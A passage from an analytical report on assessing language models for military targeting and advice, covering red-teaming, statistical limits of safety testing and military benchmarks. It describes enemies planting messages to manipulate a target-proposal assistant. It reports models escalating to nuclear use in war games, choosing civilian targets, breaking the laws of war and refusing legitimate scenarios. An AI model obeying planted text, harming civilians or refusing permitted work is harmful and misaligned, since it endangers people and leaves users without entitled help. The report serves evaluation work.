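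Even the lowest rate might be enough for an enemy. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and some scenarios are harder than others. Practice on a commercial model would probably help the enemy too. In the first competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly those from the same developer.

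Both studies found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so a headquarters that picks a model by benchmark score can't assume the model is robust.

### The Pentagon's medical pilot

The Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise, which tested three popular language models for possible use in military medicine. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services. They used fictional cases to test the models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical chatbot.

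The participants produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. The department did not name the models, saying it had masked their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. It planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

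The pilot's main strength was its choice of participants, because a clinician can recognise that a summary omits an important allergy when a professional hacker might not. The 800 findings, about four per participant, are harder to interpret because the public account doesn't include how many were duplicates, how many would have harmed a patient, or how many ordinary summaries the models got right. A hospital could use the findings as a list of things to investigate, but couldn't calculate a patient's risk from them.

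The planned benchmarks would help check whether a later model repeats a known mistake. They would not replace another round of red-teaming, because a new model may make new mistakes. The pilot also used fictional cases outside a working hospital, so it couldn't show whether a doctor at the end of a shift would notice the missing allergy.

### Why armed forces need attackers

The best argument for military red-teaming is that an enemy will try to make the system fail. Suppose testers at the headquarters draw a perfectly random sample of last year's intercepts. The enemy hadn't heard of the assistant then, so the sample contains no messages planted to make it fail, and the test records no failures of that kind. Planted messages have no stable frequency that a sample could measure, so it is more sensible to search for this hazard deliberately.

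Callahan makes a similar case for attacks that don't involve prompts. An enemy can make a commercial vehicle look like a military truck, or send fighters out of uniform, and a system that was almost perfect in a clean test may confuse civilians with combatants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also recommends that the Department of Defense allow adversarial stress testing before deployment, to fill gaps that benchmarks leave. Unlike Callahan, who works for a company that tests AI models, the federation is a non-profit.

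This argument shows that tests of ordinary use are not enough, but it doesn't establish that red-teaming is enough, because many failures happen without an adversary. No attacker caused the dates to be missing in the farmhouse case, and a red team forging messages might never have looked at old reports. The argument also doesn't count against military testing, since the department's manual for AI-enabled systems already requires attacks on the AI in its military setting.

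Callahan adds that red-team results can give operators a "user's guide" to a system's weaknesses. A guide might help with two or three clear-cut weaknesses, but an officer with sixty entries to clear won't be able to make much use of one that covers 800. Such a guide is also a form of training, which the military standard ranks among the least effective ways to reduce a risk.

Repairing the model may not be possible. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied tiny changes to images that fool image-recognition software, with little progress. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs that put several layers of protection around the model and don't depend on the model itself being secure. At the headquarters, this would mean assuming that some planted message will eventually work and making sure that it can't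 put a protected site on the target list.

### Testing the whole product

Wang and colleagues propose bringing red-teaming closer to actual use. They define a product as an application built on a model for a particular purpose, a level between the model and the full system around it. They want red teams to test products against written safety specifications, imitate realistic attackers and then extend the work to the whole system. All five authors worked at Scale AI, which would benefit if customers decided that every product needed its own tests. In its summary of the proposal, Scale AI compares combining a model with tools to mixing household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous together.

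The commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, but Sinha and colleagues, who work at a university, reached much the same conclusion about whole systems. A written specification would also address part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint, because testers would know which requirement a failure had violated.

For the target-proposal assistant, the specification might require that no protected site appears on the list, that every proposal gives the date of each report it relies on, and that text in an intercept never changes the ranking rules. Some red-teamers would play ordinary officers, and others would play enemies who can transmit messages but can't see the screen. The team would also test each safeguard separately to find out whether the model and a filter both miss the same protected site, such as a clinic.

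A specification can leave out a hazard. If its writers didn't think about dates, the assistant could meet every requirement and still propose the farmhouse. Wang and colleagues therefore ask red teams to look for harms beyond the specification. They also ask researchers to describe how the test differed from real conditions, including in the attackers' skill, resources and motivation. With that description, a red team's findings could support a specific claim in a safety case.

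Some of Wang and colleagues' other suggestions transfer badly to targeting. They argue that a developer can often limit harm by detecting and banning malicious users, or by repairing a safeguard soon after it fails. They recommend this for harms that build up over many requests, where a single bad answer is not catastrophic. But an enemy who broadcasts a planted message has no account to ban, and a repair the next morning is too late if the force bombed a clinic overnight. A red team at the headquarters should therefore concentrate on safeguards that have to work the first time, such as the filter that enforces the site list and the officer who has to notice that a single strange message has moved a building to the top of the target list.

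## How many tests would show that a system is safe enough?

A red team searches for failures, so its results don't give a failure rate. Testers at the headquarters could estimate one by drawing entries at random from the target-proposal assistant's operational profile, running each through the assistant, and having an officer review the output. Suppose no officer approves a strike on the wrong building. How much this proves depends mainly on the number of entries, and the calculation is the same for a chatbot benchmark, a missile or a self-driving car.

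### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single entry ends in an approved strike on the wrong building. The chance that n independent entries all avoid such a strike is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1 in 100, a hundred entries will all avoid one 37 per cent of the time, so a hundred entries without a wrong strike are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. At that failure rate, it takes 299 entries for the chance of no wrong strikes to fall below 5 per cent.

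The highest failure rate p that is still plausible after n tests without a failure is the one at which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

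The table applies this to the headquarters' 180 entries a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean entries needed | Time at 180 a day | Mistaken strikes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Under 2 days | 657 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 5½ months | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | About 46 years | 0.07 |

Even 46 years without a mistaken strike would not establish a low risk under the military standard, MIL-STD-882E. A rate of 0.07 mistaken strikes a year means a 6 per cent chance of at least one in a given year. The standard's example ranges classify that chance as Probable, and a Probable hazard that can kill is a High risk. To show that the chance was under 1 in 1,000 a year, the headquarters would need about 3,000 years without a mistaken strike.

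These figures also assume that the system has no failures during the test. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 entries instead of 30,000. Using more elaborate statistics, Salako and Zhao (2022) also found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed.

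### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, the test inputs represent real use, the system stays the same, and someone can reliably tell when it has failed.

Trials are often less independent than they look. The 500 test reports, for example, came from only 20 informants, 25 from each. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per informant and ρ is the correlation between results from the same informant. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 500 reports contain about as much information as 147 independent ones. If no report shows a failure, the test then rules out only failure rates above 2 per cent, whereas 500 independent reports would rule out rates above 0.6 per cent. Kaur applies this correction to benchmarks, which often contain many variations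 on a few templates, but cautions that it is only approximate.

It can also be unclear what counts as one test. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Users receive individual answers, so the number of harmful answers matters, and Kaur points out that readers can't tell from the card how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

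Salako and Zhao found that assuming that test results are independent is sometimes the cautious choice, and that in some cases a few failures justify more confidence in a system than no failures would. One plausible reason for the second finding is that an unbroken run of successes can mean the tests were repeating each other.

A clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had typed into chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. (The questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't reveal how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.)

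Developers can avoid some of this problem by testing on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a replacement. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method had predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for deliberately difficult prompts. In a version using about 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI noted that misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once, which follows from the rule of three.

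The headquarters would need a year and a half to collect 100,000 entries, so a company with millions of users has an advantage in measuring failures that occur in both chat and targeting. The headquarters could still run last year's reports through a new model, but it wouldn't learn how officers would respond to the new summaries or what the enemy will transmit next year.

A change to the system may make earlier test results worthless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired software for a long time. O'Brien therefore advises testers to keep a system unchanged during each test. If a supplier updates the assistant's model four times a year, the headquarters handles about 16,400 entries between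 updates. Even if there are no failures among them, that is too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,500, which would mean twelve mistaken strikes a year.

Some evidence may still apply after an update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that carry over results from before a change, if assessors have good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. It is easier to argue that a two-line repair to a filter is an improvement than that a retrained language model is, because retraining can change behaviour unintentionally. Refusing all updates would help only partly, since the enemy and the district would keep changing.

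An unreliable judge weakens the result too. Suppose an automated judge detects only 60 per cent of failures. If it reports none in n entries, the rate of detectable failures is below 3/n, but the true rate could be as high as 5/n. The headquarters would then need 50,000 clean entries to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the judge also rejects 2 per cent of good entries, someone will have to check about 1,000 false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that corrects for such errors when deciding whether a model's failure rate exceeds a chosen limit.

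In real operations, there may be no one to judge whether the system was right. If nobody visits a bombed farmhouse to find out who lived there, headquarters will record the strike as a success.

### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur uses similar mathematics to ask how far a clean result should change a person's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. Each test has one ceiling for results that suggest safety and another for results that suggest danger. A benchmark's most reassuring result is one with no harmful answers, and rescoring or reformatting cannot make that result more informative.

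Suppose a model with elevated risk gives harmful answers at a rate u, and an acceptable model does so at a lower rate s. After n prompts with no harmful answers, a buyer should multiply the odds that the risk is elevated by [(1 − u)/(1 − s)]<sup>n</sup>. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, if u is 1 in 1,000 and s is half that, the factor is 0.77, so a buyer who started with even odds would still put the chance of elevated risk at 44 per cent.

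The table applies Kaur's formulas to other rates. As before, it assumes 520 prompts, even odds at the start and an acceptable rate that is half the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate | Harmful answers expected at that rate | Chance of elevated risk after a clean result | Chance after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.052 | 49% | 66% |

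When the harm is common, a clean result is strong evidence of safety, because the risky model should have produced about five harmful answers. Even one harmful answer is reassuring, since it is fewer than expected. When the harm is rare, both models will probably get a clean result, so the buyer learns almost nothing from it.

Kaur examined eight widely used evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. A model that fails 1 time in 100 has a less than 5 per cent chance of completing 299 items without a failure, and seven of the suites have at least that many. None has the 2,995 items needed for the same confidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would get through the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT without a harmful answer 73 per cent of the time, and through AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

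It is even harder to show that one model is safer than another. If a new version halved a harm rate of 1 in 100, the eight suites' chances of detecting the improvement would range from 15 to 59 per cent. An 80 per cent chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each version. The audit assumes these harm rates and checks only sample size. It does not rank the suites, which measure different things; one mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

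The number of prompts needed also depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks approving an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A factor of one hundred seems low for a system that proposes targets.

### Getting more from fewer tests

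A skilled red team can provide more evidence than a large benchmark. Suppose a team can break into 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break into a model, a 50 per cent chance that the model is unsafe falls to 10 per cent after one campaign. But if the team can also break into 85 per cent of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the chance only to 40 per cent. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

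To learn the red team's success rates, testers need models whose condition they already know. The headquarters could weaken a copy of the assistant and see whether the team breaks it. Without such a check, a failed campaign might mean either that the assistant is robust or that the team isn't very good. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

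Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was low. They then tracked how the highest probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the trend to larger sets. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time.

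For the headquarters, this would be like using five days of entries to predict the next sixteen months. An error of a factor of ten is large, though, when it is the difference between one mistaken strike and ten. In the main tests of the worst single question, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The method also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as real ones, and it forecasts only the model's answers, not what an officer does with them.

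*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that can prove a minimum probability that a model will answer a given prompt harmfully. A language model writes one piece of text at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The search follows the continuations most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability, because unexplored continuations can only add to it. A high total therefore proves that the prompt is dangerous, but a low total doesn't prove that it is safe, because the search may have missed the worst continuations.

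### Military trials face the same limit

Live trials are expensive, so military testers often have much smaller samples than benchmark builders do. If a missile works in all of 20 test firings, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. (The exact formula gives 14 per cent; 3/n gives 15, because the approximation is rough for small samples.)

An exercise at the headquarters would provide better evidence, but still far from enough. Suppose twenty officers each clear sixty different entries a day for a week and approve no mistaken strikes. Those 8,400 clean entries rule out failure rates above 1 in 2,800, which still allows 23 mistaken strikes a year. The exercise is much more relevant than a benchmark with 8,400 questions, but an armed force that criticises a developer for running too few trials can't treat its own small exercise as proof.

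Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 1.1 million years between failures. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for one failure to about 114,000 years, and test budgets for such systems rarely allowed more.

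Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Each later fault tends to take longer to find, and fixing it usually lowers the failure rate by less. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

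Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. The target-proposal assistant receives inputs fairly infrequently, and a data centre could probably run three million recorded reports through its model in days.

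But the headquarters doesn't have three million realistic reports with known answers, and a faster computer won't speed up the officers' reading. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very large tests possible, which made doubts about the test equipment and how failures are judged more important.

Rare harms pose the same difficulty in testing self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within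 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Established safety standards do not rely on testing alone to show that a system is safe enough. Airliner systems have a target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that the aviation software standard set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met one. The standard called for good practice and documentation instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the civil standard that defines Safety Integrity Levels also acknowledges that testing can hardly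 demonstrate very high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini also noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the technology that protects a force from its enemy tends to conflict with simple, conservative design. Lower requirements are easier to test, but they do not make a system safer for civilians.

### Evidence beyond counting

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a week without failure should give it only an even chance of getting through the next week. The chance of getting through the next year would be about 2 per cent. Engineers usually know more than this, because they have seen how the system works and can limit what it does. Much of formal assurance consists of collecting and checking that knowledge.

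*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that assessors of self-driving cars should combine road test results with evidence from design and verification. A researcher made the same objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that nobody would build a car without taking precautions first. But the researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence in a car after it has driven safely depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

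Suppose engineers have inspected the code of the filter that blocks protected sites and, from this design evidence, are 90 per cent sure that it has no fault. If it does have one, they expect it to let a protected site through once in 10,000 attempts. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the chance of a fault falls from 10 to 6 per cent, and the failure rate, averaged over the cases with and without a fault, is about 1 in 160,000. Without the inspection, the same tests would only rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,700. Most of the confidence comes from the inspection, so the calculation is worthless unless the 90 per cent figure is justified.

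Such a figure is hard to justify. If a company has built ten successful systems with the same method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, provided it is similar to the others. A mathematical proof could be stronger evidence, but it applies to a description of the filter and its surroundings. If the site list omits a clinic, proving the code correct won't protect the clinic. It is also hard to see what engineers could inspect in a language model to become 90 per cent sure that it never misreads a report.

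Redundancy can reduce the number of tests dramatically. If the model makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 entries, and an independent safeguard misses one in 1,000 of those, only one entry in a million gets past both. Testers can check each part with about 3,000 clean trials instead of three million. (The trials of the safeguard must be cases in which the model has already gone wrong.)

This works only if the two parts fail independently, and experiments give good reason to doubt that they do. Butler and Finelli describe a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Some problems are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. To show that two parts rarely fail together, testers have to observe them together,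 which again requires millions of trials.

The headquarters should therefore choose safeguards that work in different ways. A second language model might misread the same slang as the first, but a recent drone image doesn't depend on the translation. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends thinking about this early and keeping the number of interacting parts small, so that analysts can work out how the whole system fails.

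Restricting a system's use lowers the reliability it needs. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. The headquarters could limit the assistant to one language, one district and reports with a second source. If that reduced the workload from 65,700 entries a year to 6,570, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about two mistaken strikes every three years instead of twenty. Testers would also have fewer kinds of report to cover.

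Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever proposing one numerical limit for all software. They think what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Engineers may be able to justify a much stronger safety claim about a filter with a few hundred lines of code than about the model whose proposals it checks.

Monitoring lets testers keep collecting evidence after a system enters service. The headquarters could first run the assistant without showing its proposals to the officers who choose targets. This would put no one at risk, and a year without a dangerous proposal would rule out a rate above 1 in 21,900. The headquarters could then use the assistant in one district and expand only as the results accumulated. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a similar staged approach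 for self-driving cars, in which a company limits early exposure while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions.

Staged use makes the people in the first district bear the risk while the headquarters collects evidence. It also depends on someone noticing mistakes, so the headquarters would need investigators to check a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about.

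## What have military-specific tests of language models found?

General benchmark scores don't show whether a model will recommend a nuclear threat or propose a strike on a clinic, so researchers have written tests about such decisions. These tests revealed problems that general scores had not. Models may give different advice when researchers repeat a question, their advice depends on which country they are advising, and some refuse most of the sensitive questions that soldiers might ask. But none of the studies tested a working system with officers who had to act on its advice. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

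### What models advise governments to do

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests models' foreign-policy advice with 400 scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has rejected an old border treaty and must decide whether to accept the border anyway or send troops to occupy the disputed area. Putting different countries into the roles turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. Seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each question by choosing from two or three options. The researchers ran the commercial models five times and the open ones once, with randomness turned off. The results are the share of answers of each type, because the questions have no right answers.

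When given two options, the models usually advised against force. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Callahan, whose employer, Scale AI, sells tests of this kind, cites the study as evidence of "often escalatory biases" but does not mention that the models usually advised against force in the two-option questions. The choice of options also affected the results. Gemini often advised force when it had two options, but mostly chose a threat of force when the researchers added that as a third.

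Those seven models are now obsolete, and the pattern by country may be too. The same two organisations later tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control, non-proliferation and proliferation. The researchers asked each version of each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons most often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) and least often when they advised the United States (10 per cent).

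The two benchmarks use different questions and tested different models, so it is unclear whether newer models have become more cautious on behalf of the United States. A difference between countries is also not necessarily a bias. In a sample of answers the researchers read, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and a planner may well want advice that fits a country's actual policy.

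A model's behaviour on one subject also did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose against escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of answers. The answer options may explain some of that reluctance. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

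### Crises that unfold over time

A multiple-choice question can't show how a model reacts to an opponent, so other researchers have used simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which one model at a time played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

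All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in some form, and most did so even when the scenario began peacefully. They tended to build up their arsenals, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their prompts probably affected the results. The models are also far too old to support a claim about current ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a newer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

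Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The ladder ranks a threat of all-out nuclear attack above tactical use, so these figures could include games in which a model made such a threat without using a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the simulation randomly made some actions more severe to imitate accidents. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession, even when it was losing.

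Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had time limits, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. It would still make sense to test whether the target-proposal assistant's list changes when an officer types that the strike planners need ten names by dawn.

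These rates differ greatly from those in the 2026 nuclear benchmark, where every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to choose it. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 28 per cent of games. That is still well below 64 per cent, so the presence of an opponent, the goal of winning and the deadlines probably account for much of the rest. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in the benchmark and reckless in the games, so a buyer who had read only one of the studies would have a misleading idea of the model.

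### Comparisons with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is the main comparison of language models with experienced people in the same crisis. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national-security experts and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised a US president during a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, then again after an American AI weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts, in 80 games for each set-up.

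The players could choose from 21 actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first round, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

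The simulated discussions were poor. The simulated experts hardly disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. This is a good reason not to replace the twenty officers in an operational test with simulated ones to save money.

All three models are old, and the 2026 nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Newer models may therefore be closer to experts or further away. Even a close match would not show that a model's advice was good, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action was clearly best.

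### The same crisis, different answers

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a version of the same Taiwan game to test whether a model gives the same advice each time it is asked. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote recommendations in their own words. Each model answered 20 times in each of 20 simulations, and software scored every pair of answers within a simulation from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). To interpret the scores, the researchers first ran the software on altered texts. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning.

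All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one answer to the next. Turning off the random element in a model's answers did not make its advice consistent. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the random element did. Two officers rarely describe a situation in the same words, so a headquarters could get different advice from the same facts.

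These models are old too, but this finding has held up better than most. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, newer models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened on 13 per cent of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Part of the variation came from the random element in how the models generate answers, which the researchers had left on.

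General benchmarks often hide this problem because they report only an average. If the assistant proposes the farmhouse one time in five when it reads a certain report, a tester who gives it the report once has an 80 per cent chance of missing the error, and one who does so five times has a 33 per cent chance. Consistency does not prove that a model is safe, either. Gemini answered the escalation questions most consistently, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

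### Knowing the law and applying it

Some benchmarks test knowledge of military subjects. The US Army's MilBench tests models' knowledge of the Army, but Johns and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether a model stays within limits on its conduct. Their own benchmark, ARMOR 2025, has 519 multiple-choice questions on military law and ethics. Language models drafted the questions from official documents, and people checked them. Of the 21 models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, while the small Mistral 7B scored 81.1 per cent.

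The questions mostly test whether a model can recognise a rule. In one, a strike would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out the attack, or that there are no restrictions. The question doesn't test whether a model can judge if 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question covers the paperwork for generals' financial disclosures, which has little to do with choosing targets.

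A model can know these rules and still break them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets. All three chose civilian targets, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. GPT-4o had one of the two best scores on ARMOR 2025, so that score was not enough to show that it would follow the law.

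*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model wrote a plan of action. Three language models then voted on whether each plan was lawful, using checklists from three experts in military law. The table shows seven of the nine models tested.

| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
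|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also the judges, so small differences near the top of the table may not mean much, but this can't explain the wide gap between large and small models. Small models matter because they can run on a laptop in the field, where there may be no connection to a data centre. Engineers often compress them to save memory, and in the tests compression made them worse. Llama-3.2-3B respected 31 per cent of the legal constraints in its normal form and 7.5 per cent in its most compressed form. This supports the Department of Defense manual's advice to check a model again after moving it to military hardware.

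When models broke the law, they usually had not mentioned the relevant rule, which suggests that they overlooked it. The commercial models refused the scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues attribute this to company policies on sensitive subjects. They had removed the names, however, so the models may have recognised the conflict from other details. If so, the models may also have memorised how some of the battles turned out. The researchers could check thoroughly for memorised material only in the open models.

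### Refusing legitimate questions

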